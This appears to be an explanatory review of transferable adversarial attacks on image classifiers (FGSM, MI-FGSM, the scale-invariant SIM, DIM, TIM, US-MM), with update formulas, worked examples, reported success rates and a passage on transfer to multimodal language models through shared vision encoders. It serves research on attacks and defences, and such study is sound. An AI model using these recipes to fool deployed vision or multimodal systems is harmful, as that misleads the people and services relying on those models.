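# Scale-invariant and structure-invariant input transformations in transferable adversarial attacks on image models

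## Adversarial images, surrogate models and the transfer problem

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a person still sees a dog in the changed photograph, but the model labels it an airplane. Anyone with a copy of a model can compute such an image fairly easily, but the same image often fails on a different model. Many papers address this problem, and two of the best-known techniques temporarily alter the image during the computation. The scale-invariant method (SIM), which Lin, Song and colleagues introduced in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses progressively dimmed copies of the image. The structure-invariant attack (SIA), from *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023), cuts the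 image into blocks and transforms each block at random. Both methods average the gradients from the altered copies and use the result to update the adversarial image.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large share of adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. Researchers call this property transferability. A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose gradients the attacker can calculate, and then tries it on a victim model without using the victim's gradients. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the model's inner workings, as with the surrogate, and black-box otherwise. Some black-box attacks send the victim a long series of queries and learn from the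 answers, but transfer attacks do not need these queries.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much each pixel value may change. A digital colour image stores three values per pixel, each between 0 and 255. Researchers commonly set ε to 16, so no value may change by more than 16. If pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1, the same budget is 16/255. The figure goes back at least to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), where most experiments used an ε of 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

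An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer. The difference matters a good deal on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where an untargeted attack may succeed by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones, made with the methods of the time, almost never kept their target label on a second model. A high untargeted score is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could choose the victim model's answer.

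Studies report attack success rates, but they do not all calculate them the same way. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, count the share of all adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" as the share of examples that fool the victim among those that fooled the surrogate. If 800 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate, and the victim errs on 400 of those and on 20 others, the success rate is 42% by the benchmark's formula and 50% by the survey's. The two figures nearly match only for attacks that fool the surrogate almost every time. A victim may also misclassify some images without any attack, so Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017),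 in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used only images that all seven of their models classified correctly.

### Three update rules

Nearly every attack in this literature builds on one of three short formulas. All three use the model's loss, $J(x, y)$, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label $y$ for the image $x$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The attack chooses the direction of these adjustments using the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

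The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by the full budget. These small changes can add up to a large change in the output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them, and that this also helps explain why different networks fail on the same images.

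Kurakin and colleagues turned the single step into many small ones. Their version, now usually called I-FGSM (I for iterative), recalculates the gradient after each step:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, starting from the clean image $x_0 = x$, and α is the step size. The Clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. A common setting today is ten steps with α = 1.6, just enough to reach a budget of ε = 16.

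The momentum version, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong and colleagues. It keeps a running total $g_t$ of past gradients, which starts at zero, and steps in the direction of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients get. At μ = 0 the formula reduces to I-FGSM. At μ = 1, the usual choice and roughly the best one in Dong and colleagues' tests, all past gradients count equally. The formula divides each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which keeps a step with unusually large gradients from outweighing the others.

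An invented image with only three pixel values shows the rules at work, with ε = 16, α = 1.6 and μ = 1:

| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 120 | 60 | 250 |
| Gradient at step 1 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Image after step 1 | 121.6 | 58.4 | 251.6 |
| Gradient at step 2 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Running total after step 2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| MI-FGSM image after step 2 | 123.2 | 56.8 | 253.2 |
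| I-FGSM image after step 2 | 120.0 | 56.8 | 253.2 |

The absolute values of the first gradient add up to 0.10, so its normalised form is (0.3, −0.1, 0.6), and each image value moves by 1.6 in the direction of its gradient's sign. The second gradient, normalised in the same way, is (−0.2, −0.3, 0.5). The sign for value A has flipped, so I-FGSM moves A back to 120. MI-FGSM adds −0.2 to the earlier 0.3 and increases A again because the total is positive. FGSM would have moved the clean image's values to 136, 44 and 266 in a single step, and clipping would have reduced the last of these to 255.

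### Why an attack on one model fails on another

Taking more steps makes an attack stronger on the surrogate but not more transferable. Wang and colleagues computed examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. They tested them on several models, including a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and relates the patches to one another. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 with 99.6% of its examples and the vision transformer with 7.5%. Single-step FGSM was weaker on ResNet-50, at 49.2%, but better on the transformer, at 11.9%. Momentum raised the rate on the transformer to only 14.5%, while keeping 99.9% on ResNet-50. Victims closer in design to the surrogate are easier to fool. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, I-FGSM reached 36.5%.

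Dong and colleagues had seen the same pattern among convolutional networks nine years earlier. As they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, its success against black-box models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They attributed this to different models learning similar but not identical boundaries between categories. Around any given image, a model has some unusual regions where it errs and other models do not, and an attack that greedily follows one model's gradient tends to end up in such a region.

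This resembles overfitting, in which a model does very well on its training data but poorly on new data because it has learned quirks of the particular examples. In the analogy Lin and colleagues draw, the pixels of the adversarial example correspond to a model's weights, since both are what the optimisation adjusts. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, the victims to the test data, and transferability to generalisation. The analogy makes poor transfer seem almost inevitable, because attacking one surrogate is like training on a single example.

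The analogy with overfitting also suggests well-tried remedies from machine learning. One is a better optimiser, such as one that uses momentum. Another is more training data, which in this setting means more surrogates. Dong and colleagues computed MI-FGSM examples on three networks at once and fooled a fourth, Inception-v3, 87.9% of the time. With any one of the three as the only surrogate, the rate was between 53.6% and 69.8%. This is good evidence for the analogy, though all four networks belong to the same broad family. However, somebody has to train or find the additional surrogates, and the attack has to run them all.

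In ordinary training, data augmentation reduces the need to collect more photographs by cropping, rotating or resizing existing ones and treating the results as new. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to attacks in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resizing and padding the image before calculating gradients. They also drew on earlier work showing that simple transformations can make an adversarial example harmless, which means that an example that still works after transformation has passed a harder test. Lin and colleagues later called the idea model augmentation, reasoning that one model preceded by different transformations acts like several models.

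### The transform-and-average loop

The later methods mostly fill in one general procedure. At each step the attack makes $N$ transformed copies of the current image, $T_1(x_t)$ to $T_N(x_t)$, feeds each to the surrogate and averages the resulting gradients:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_t} J(T_i(x_t), y)$$

The remaining steps are the same as in MI-FGSM, with this average replacing the single gradient. The attack normalises $\bar{g}_t$, adds it to the running total, moves each pixel value by α according to the sign of the total, clips the result, and repeats from the new image.

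The subscript in $\nabla_{x_t}$ means that the attack calculates each gradient with respect to the untransformed image, which is the one it changes. To do this, it works backwards through the transformation as well as the model. If $T_i$ moves the picture two pixels to the right, for instance, the gradient has to move two pixels back to the left before it can join the average. This is why attacks of this kind use differentiable transformations, those through which a gradient can pass. Because the gradients apply to the untransformed image, the shifting or dimming need not appear in the result, and the victim model receives the original image plus a perturbation within the budget. The extra copies add computation, since ten steps with five copies each take 50 gradient calculations, while plain MI-FGSM takes ten.

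Gu and colleagues write the goal behind the loop as a single expression, in which δ is the perturbation and the symbol $\mathbb{E}_T$ means the average over random transformations:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_T\, J(T(x + \delta), y) \quad \text{with no entry of } \delta \text{ larger than } \epsilon \text{ in size}$$

The attack estimates that average using the $N$ copies as a sample. The methods differ mainly in what $T$ does and how many copies they use. Xie and colleagues' attack uses one randomly transformed image per step, while SIM and SIA use several.

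A similar expression had appeared earlier for another purpose. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted adversarial images and objects that would still fool a classifier when photographed from different angles and in different light. Their method, expectation over transformation, samples such distortions at every step, differentiates through them and raises the average probability of a chosen wrong label. It penalises the average visible difference instead of capping each pixel value. On 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target label, the resulting examples were classified as the target in 96.4% of freshly sampled transformations. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

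All of this work was white-box, used a single classifier, Inception-v3, and did not test whether the examples fooled other models. Xie and colleagues distinguished their own attack by its aims, which were to fool black-box models and reduce overfitting, and by its lack of an averaging step. The last difference no longer separates the two lines of work, since SIM and SIA do average, but they still choose transformations for different reasons. Athalye and colleagues chose distortions they expected to occur between the object and the classifier, whereas a transfer attack can use distortions that will never occur in the target model's inputs, provided they keep the perturbation from depending on features peculiar to the surrogate.

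### From classifiers to models that handle text

The same question arises for models that do more than assign labels. A vision encoder turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A vision-language pre-training (VLP) model learns to match images with texts. CLIP, the best-known example, trains a vision encoder and a text encoder together so that a photograph and its caption receive similar vectors; ALBEF adds further layers that combine the two. A multimodal large language model (MLLM, also called LVLM in some papers) takes images and text and answers in text. In a common design, a vision encoder, often from a CLIP-like model, encodes the picture, a small connecting module converts the vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the reply. Two such systems may therefore share an encoder or use closely related ones. A perturbation that greatly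 changes an image's vectors in one system could plausibly do so in the other, and the language model would then receive a wrong description of the picture. How often this happens has to be tested, because developers sometimes retrain the encoder and the later parts may absorb some of the damage. Free-text answers also have no single correct label, which complicates counting errors.

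## The scale-invariant method: averaging gradients over dimmed copies

In the scale-invariant method (SIM), "scale" means the intensity of the pixels, not the size of the picture. The method divides all pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 in the five copies, while the height and width stay the same. In symbols, copy number $i$ is

$$S_i(x) = \frac{x}{2^i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

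These copies serve as $T$ in the transform-and-average loop. The factors are not random, so the attack uses the same five at every step.

Lin and colleagues reached this choice through a more general argument. Instead of training or finding more surrogates, they wanted to derive extra models from the one they already had, and they set out two definitions for the purpose. A transformation $T$ is loss-preserving if, for any image $x$ with correct label $y$,

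$$J(T(x), y) \approx J(x, y)$$

In other words, the network should do about as well on the transformed image as on the original. Model augmentation then means building a new model $f'$ from the old model $f$ and such a transformation:

$$f'(x) = f(T(x))$$

The new model transforms each input image and classifies the result with the old weights. Without the first definition, the second would be trivial, because even a transformation that turned every photograph into noise would produce a "new model". That model would be useless, and fooling it would not help fool a working classifier.

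To test whether intensity scaling qualifies, Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 ImageNet images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss of several classifiers, including Inception-v3. The loss stayed roughly flat for factors from 0.1 to 1.3. They called this the scale-invariant property of deep networks and built the attack on it.

The test leaves some room for doubt because it averages the loss over 1,000 images, while the definition applies to any image. The average can stay flat while the loss rises on some images and falls on others. The darkest of SIM's five copies is also scaled by 1/16 (0.0625), which is below the lowest factor tested.

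### The attack, line by line

The full attack, SI-NI-FGSM, combines the dimmed copies with a look-ahead step from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a classic optimisation method. Ordinary momentum calculates the gradient at the current image and adds it to the running total. Since the old total will move the image further in its own direction anyway, Nesterov's method first moves ahead along that total and calculates the gradient there, so a change in the slope affects the update one step sooner. NI-FGSM is the attack with the look-ahead but no dimmed copies, and SIM refers to the copies alone, which work with any update rule.

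SI-NI-FGSM starts by setting the step size to $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, where $T$ now stands for the number of steps. Each step begins with the look-ahead along the running total $g_t$:

$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

The attack then makes $m$ dimmed copies of this look-ahead image, feeds each one to the surrogate and averages the gradients:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J(S_i(x_t^{nes}), y)$$

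The attack then uses the average $\bar{g}$ in the same momentum update as MI-FGSM. The update starts from $x_t$, not the look-ahead image, which the attack uses only to calculate gradients.

After its first step, the invented three-pixel image from the previous section had the values 121.6, 58.4 and 251.6, and its running total was 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. With α = 1.6 and μ = 1, the look-ahead image is 122.08, 58.24 and 252.56. The method makes a half-intensity copy, with values 61.04, 29.12 and 126.28, and three darker ones. It then computes the surrogate's gradient for the look-ahead image and each of the four copies, and uses the average of the five gradients to update the running total.

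The paper has two inconsistencies that affect reproduction of the attack. Lin and colleagues give a budget of 16, 16 steps and a step size of 1.6, but their rule $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ would give a step size of 1. A step size of 1.6 would match the usual ten steps. Their formula for SIM also sums over copies from 0 to $m$, while their algorithm sums from 0 to $m-1$, so with $m = 5$ the formula uses six copies and the algorithm uses five. Later implementations follow the algorithm.

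Taken literally, NI-FGSM is almost the same attack as MI-FGSM, because its look-ahead barely changes the image. The momentum update divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so the sizes of the entries add up to 1. A 299-by-299 colour image has 268,203 values, which makes the average entry tiny. After nine steps, the look-ahead would shift an average pixel value by at most 9 × 1.6 / 268,203, or about 0.00005 on a scale of 0 to 255. ARES, a software library of adversarial attacks, divides by the sum, but Torchattacks, another such library, divides by the mean absolute value. The average entry then has a size of 1, and the first look-ahead moves an average pixel value by the full 1.6. The choice of divisor makes no difference in plain MI-FGSM, because changing it only multiplies the running total by a constant, and the update uses only the signs.

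### Similar losses, different gradients

The name "scale-invariant" suggests that the attack works because networks are indifferent to intensity. A short derivation shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the loss were exactly invariant for every image in the neighbourhood of $x$:

$$J(s x, y) = J(x, y) \quad \text{for each of the five factors } s$$

Two functions that are equal throughout a neighbourhood have the same slope there, so differentiating both sides gives

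$$\nabla_x J(s x, y) = \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

If dimming never changed the network's loss, all five copies would yield the same gradient, and their average would equal the gradient of the undimmed image. SI-NI-FGSM would then produce the same adversarial image as NI-FGSM with five times the computation. Any gain must come from copies on which the network has a similar loss but different gradients.

An image and its dimmed copy can have similar losses but different gradients. For example, the loss might be 0.10 on the full-intensity image and 0.11 on the half-intensity copy, and raising one pixel value of the original by 1 might change these losses to 0.12 and 0.09. The slopes are then +0.02 and −0.02, which cancel in the average. If a second pixel value has slopes of +0.02 and +0.01, they average to +0.015. The attack will raise the second value, while its change to the first will depend mostly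 on earlier steps. Averaging therefore favours changes that raise the loss at several intensities. The evidence on whether these changes also work better on other networks is empirical and comes from the success rates.

The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies pixel values by weights and usually adds a constant, the bias. Halving all the pixel values has the same effect on this layer as halving its weights and leaving the bias unchanged. SIM's five "models" are therefore one network with five settings of its first-layer weights and identical later layers. As the image gets darker, the biases throughout the network matter more relative to the picture. This can switch some of the network's units on or off, which changes the gradient. The five models differ less than five separately trained networks would, but they need no extra training.

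### How much each copy counts

The five copies do not necessarily contribute equally to the average. Raising a pixel value in the original image by 1 raises it by only 0.5 in the half-intensity copy and by 0.0625 in the darkest one. The chain rule of calculus expresses this as

$$\nabla_x J\!\left(\frac{x}{2^i}, y\right) = \frac{1}{2^i} \, \nabla_z J(z, y) \quad \text{at } z = \frac{x}{2^i}$$

The gradient on the right is the local gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the copy's own pixel values. If all five copies have equally large local gradients, their contributions are in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1.

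| Copy | Factor | A value of 200 becomes | Share if the attack differentiates with respect to the original | Share if it differentiates with respect to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 52% | 20% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 100 | 26% | 20% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 50 | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 25 | 6% | 20% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 12.5 | 3% | 20% |

On this assumption, SIM mainly attacks the original and the half-intensity copy, and the two darkest copies hardly matter. The assumption may well be wrong for a given network. If invariance were exact, the local gradient at the darkest copy would be 16 times as large as at the original, which would cancel the factor of 1/16 and give all five copies the same influence.

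The last column of the table is there because software differs on this point. Torchattacks differentiates with respect to the original image, so the factors of $1/2^i$ apply. ARES differentiates with respect to each dimmed copy, which drops them. Both methods work because dimming leaves every pixel in its place and the two gradients of any one copy point in the same direction. The ARES shortcut would assign gradients to the wrong pixels in an attack that shifts or rotates the image. The two libraries mix the copies in different proportions, so two scores for "SIM" may come from somewhat different attacks. ARES also uses a single copy by default, so it does no dimming unless the user asks for more copies.

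The effect of the scaling $x/2^i$ also depends on the range of the pixel values. Both libraries expect values between 0 and 1, where zero is black, so dividing by 2 darkens the picture. Software for Inception networks often uses values between −1 and 1, where zero is a medium grey, so the same division moves every pixel towards grey and makes the picture look washed out. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a value of 200 then becomes about 164 instead of 100, and a value of 50 becomes about 89 instead of 25.

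### What the dimmed copies add to the success rate

Lin and colleagues' clearest test of the dimmed copies compares NI-FGSM with SI-NI-FGSM, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Both attacks include the look-ahead, but only SI-NI-FGSM uses the copies, so the copies account for the whole difference in success rate. That rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies, and the images chosen were ones that the models nearly always classified correctly without an attack. Adding the copies raised the rate from 52.6% to 76.0% on Inception-v4, a network of similar design, and from 12.9% to 31.6% on an adversarially trained model, which had learned from adversarial examples as well as ordinary photographs.

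SI-NI-FGSM calculates five times as many gradients, but the extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because taking more steps on a single network does little for transfer and can reduce it. The defended model still classified about two thirds of the images correctly.

The same paper reports a much higher average success rate, 93.5%, against three adversarially trained models. That result comes from combining SI-NI-FGSM with random resizing and with a technique that makes the attack less sensitive to shifts, and from using four surrogates instead of one. The increase from 31.6% to 93.5% therefore reflects three additional surrogates and two other transformations, and it also compares a result on one target model with an average over three. The separate contributions may not sum to the total gain, because how much a technique helps can depend on which others are already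 in use. The gain of about 19 points is a better guide than the 93.5% to what dimming can do by itself.

Dimming (SIM) compares well with random resizing and shifting when each is used alone. In *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023) added each transformation separately to MI-FGSM, without the look-ahead, and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images provided by Lin and colleagues. They measured the share of all 1,000 images that the victim misclassified. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, SIM reached 67.3%, random resizing 39.1% and shifting 36.4%. They used each of six networks as the surrogate and tested on the other five. SIM beat both alternatives in all 30 pairings, with rates from 64.5% to 94.3%.

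SIM had an advantage here because it averages five gradients per step, while the other two attacks normally use one. All six networks were ordinary convolutional classifiers. None was adversarially trained, although the shifting technique was originally meant for attacking such models.

### Where the tolerance for dimming might come from

Lin and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation might be why the loss stays flat, but left the question to future work. Batch normalisation is a step inside many networks that subtracts the mean from a layer's values, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by learned amounts. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, so halving every value entering the step would halve both of them too, and the result would stay the same.

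The problem with this conjecture is that a trained classifier normally uses a mean and standard deviation stored from training. It subtracts the same amount from a dark image as from a bright one, so the difference in intensity does not cancel. For this reason, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, treat batch normalisation as an obstacle to invariance. Their paper, which is not about attacks, starts from the observation that if the input to most parts of a network is multiplied by a positive factor, the output is multiplied by the same factor. Halving the input to a convolution without a bias halves its output, and the same is true of pooling and of ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In a network built only from such parts, dimming the image multiplies every category's final score by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest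 and the predicted category does not change.

Geng and colleagues trained networks with and without biases and tested them on images at decreasing intensity. A ResNet-50 without biases classified 73.82% of ImageNet test images correctly at every factor from 1 down to 0.0001. The version with biases did slightly better on normal images and then declined:

| Factor | ResNet-50 accuracy with biases |
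|---|---|
| 1 | 75.37% |
| 0.25 | 66.72% |
| 0.125 | 53.62% |
| 0.1 | 47.27% |
| 0.075 | 37.61% |
| 0.05 | 21.81% |

SIM's darkest copy, at 0.0625, falls between the last two rows, where this network gets most images wrong. This decline is hard to reconcile with a loss that is flat down to 0.1, but the two tests used different networks, and one measured accuracy while the other measured loss. The result also depends on whether pixel values are multiplied before or after the centring that many classifiers apply. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with biases fell from 67.62% to 19.86% already at a factor of 0.25. Tolerance for dimming thus seems to vary a good deal across ordinary networks and datasets, and it would be unwise to assume it for a new surrogate without checking.

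Results from VGG-16 give another reason to doubt that batch normalisation explains the attack's success. VGG-16, one of the surrogates in Wang, Ying and colleagues' comparison, has no batch normalisation in its standard form. SIM examples computed on it still fooled the other five networks between 65.5% and 84.9% of the time, well ahead of examples made with resizing or shifting. This suggests that SIM can work well without batch normalisation in the surrogate, though it doesn't show whether VGG-16's loss is flat under dimming.

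Geng and colleagues' invariance also differs from the one Lin and colleagues defined. Geng and colleagues' property concerns the predicted category, while Lin and colleagues' loss-preserving transformation has to keep the loss about the same. For example, a network without biases might give the correct one of two categories a score of 4 and the other a score of 0. The usual conversion to probabilities gives the correct category 0.98, for a loss of 0.02. At half intensity, the scores are 2 and 0, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. At one sixteenth, the probability falls to 0.56 and the loss rises to 0.58, although the predicted category is still correct.

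SIM would gain very little from such a network. With two categories, the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the gradients of all five copies point in the same direction. With 1,000 categories, the gradients differ somewhat, because the network spreads its probability more evenly over the wrong categories as the image gets darker, and the gradient then pushes towards more of them at once. In an ordinary network, the biases add further differences between the copies. The biases that prevent exact invariance are therefore probably a source of the attack's benefit, as long as the network still recognises the picture.

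### Evenly spaced factors in place of halving

Repeated halving soon makes the copies nearly black. A sixth copy would keep 1/32 of the original intensity, and in a tenth copy even a white pixel would have a value of only about 0.5 out of 255. Wang, Ying and colleagues criticised SIM for this. In their tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SIM's average success against five other networks was highest with five copies and declined when they added more. They argued that this was because the gradients of nearly black copies carry little useful information about the image.

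Geng and colleagues' work offers some support for this. They ran several modern classifiers, including ResNets and a vision transformer, on completely black images and found that the outputs strongly favoured certain categories. A black image contains nothing to recognise, so this skew has to come from the network's own constants, and the same constants will dominate the output for an image that is almost black.

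However, if the attack differentiates with respect to the original image, the chain rule shrinks the gradients from darker copies. Assuming equally large local gradients, a sixth copy then contributes less than 2% of the total, which is hardly enough to do damage, compared with one sixth if the attack differentiates with respect to the copy. Wang, Ying and colleagues' formula for SIM takes the gradient with respect to the original, but the algorithm for their own method takes it with respect to the transformed copy. If they also ran SIM that way, part of the decline may come from that choice rather than from halving itself. The decline could also come from local gradients that grow as the image darkens.

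Their remedy is to set a lowest factor $L$ and a highest factor $H$ and to space the $m$ copies evenly between them:

$$U_i(x) = \left( L + i \cdot \frac{H - L}{m - 1} \right) x, \qquad i = 0, \dots, m-1$$

They chose $L = 0.1$ and $H = 0.75$. With five copies, the factors are 0.10, 0.26, 0.43, 0.59 and 0.75. They had also considered keeping the halving and adding a lower limit, but most copies would then have factors just above the limit and yield nearly the same gradient.

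This list omits the undimmed image, which supplies about half of the gradient in SIM by the chain-rule estimate. Wang, Ying and colleagues tried values of $H$ from 0.5 to 1 and found little difference between them, except that $H = 1$ did worse. They suspected that including the unaltered image encourages overfitting to the surrogate, which fits the general argument for transforming images. The image that contributes most to SIM's gradient may therefore also be the least useful for transfer.

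With one to five copies, however, even spacing performed about as well as halving. With more than five, its success rate kept rising while SIM's fell. The criticism therefore matters mainly to anyone who wants to use more than the usual five copies.

The complete method, US-MM, has much higher scores because it adds a second component, a "mix mask" made from a photograph of something else. With the pixel values of that photograph $x'$ between 0 and 1, the mask is

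$$M = (1 - r) + 2r \cdot x'$$

and the attack multiplies each pixel value of the dimmed copy by the corresponding entry. At $r = 0.5$, the value Wang, Ying and colleagues chose, the entries lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Dark areas of the second photograph darken the copy and bright areas brighten it, so the mask is itself a kind of intensity scaling with a different factor for each pixel value.

US-MM examples computed on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 92.8% of the time, against 67.3% for SIM. But US-MM combines five factors with three masks, so it calculates 15 gradients per step, three times as many as SIM. Admix is a fairer comparison because it also calculates 15. This earlier attack, which adds a faint second image instead of multiplying by a mask, reached 81.6%. The comparison with Admix still favours US-MM somewhat, because Wang, Ying and colleagues chose $L$, $H$ and $r$ for how well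 they worked against the same five victim networks.

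## Resizing, shifting, mixing and filtering the whole image

SIM's copies differ only in intensity, so every object keeps its size and position. Other attacks resize the image, shift it, mix in a second photograph or change the balance between its coarse and fine detail. Some average the gradients from many copies at each step, while others use a single copy.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues' attack, now usually called DIM (diverse inputs method), starts with an image of 299 by 299 pixels. At each step, with a probability of 0.5, it resizes the image to a random size from 299 to 329 pixels and places it at a random position on an empty canvas of 330 by 330. Otherwise it uses the unaltered image.

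The attack then has to pass the gradient back to the original pixels. Each pixel of the enlarged picture is a weighted mix of nearby original pixels. If a new pixel takes 70% of its value from original pixel A and 30% from its neighbour B, 70% of its gradient goes to A and 30% to B. The attack discards the gradient on the empty border because no original pixel affects the border.

Many papers use "scaling" for both resizing and SIM's dimming. Enlarging an image by 10% widens a dog from 150 to 165 pixels but barely changes its brightness. DIM therefore relies on models recognising objects at slightly different sizes and positions, not in darker images.

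DIM uses only one copy per step, but momentum adds up the gradients from differently resized versions over the whole attack. Xie and colleagues tested DIM with a budget of 15 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Adding it to MI-FGSM raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 36.6% to 63.9%, but only from 8.9% to 14.3% on an adversarially trained version of Inception-v3. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing with padding transferred best.

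Resizing can also make an attack worse. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones. Their version of DIM shrinks the image slightly and pads it back to its original size. On ImageNet, it raised an ordinary surrogate's average success rate on four victim models from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered an adversarially trained surrogate's from 76.0% to 65.7%, which was still the higher of the two. Resizing had about four times the effect of shifting when they separated the two operations.

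As a possible explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that DIM distorts the gradient by a similar amount on both kinds of surrogate but also averages out noise. This would help the attack overall on an ordinary model, whose gradient is noisy, but not on an adversarially trained one, whose gradient has little noise to remove. On CIFAR-100, the effect was at most 1.5 percentage points and did not reverse direction. Even so, anyone who tests a defence using an adversarially trained surrogate should also try the attack without DIM, because otherwise the defence may look stronger than it is.

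### Shifting the image by blurring the gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, designed the translation-invariant method (TIM) to attack models with defences. They had observed that defended models rely on different regions of an image than ordinary models do. To make perturbations depend less on the exact regions the surrogate relies on, they proposed attacking many shifted copies of the image at once.

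Let $T_{ij}$ shift the image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, with neither shift larger than $k$, and let the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. The attack tries to maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, J(T_{ij}(x), y)$$

With $k = 7$ there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, which would require 225 gradients at every step. TIM gets by with one. To see how, write $G(z)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to whatever picture $z$ enters the model. By the chain rule, each copy contributes the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back by the same distance:

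$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, J(T_{ij}(x), y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big)$$

This is exact, apart from pixels that leave the frame. The approximation comes next. Dong, Pang and colleagues assume that a small shift of the picture leaves the model's gradient unchanged:

$$G(T_{ij}(x)) \approx G(x)$$

Every term then contains the same gradient, so the sum becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, T_{-i,-j}(G(x)) = W * G(x)$$

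A sum of weighted, shifted copies of one array is a convolution, written with the star, and the grid of weights $W$ is its kernel. When the weights are positive, the convolution acts as a blur. TIM calculates the gradient at the unshifted image, blurs it and uses the result in the normal update.

Suppose a row of five pixel values has the gradients 1, −2, 6, −1 and 2, and the kernel gives each gradient a weight of 1/2 and its two neighbours 1/4 each. The middle three gradients become 0.75, 2.25 and 1.5. An attack would lower the second and fourth values and raise the third without the blur, but raises all three with it, which is why TIM's perturbations look smoother.

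The assumption is harder to defend than it first appears. Dong, Pang and colleagues checked it by shifting 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels and found that the loss changed little. However, the approximation concerns the gradient, and a constant loss implies something different. Suppose that $J(T_{ij}(x), y) = J(x, y)$ for every image near $x$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big) = G(x)$$

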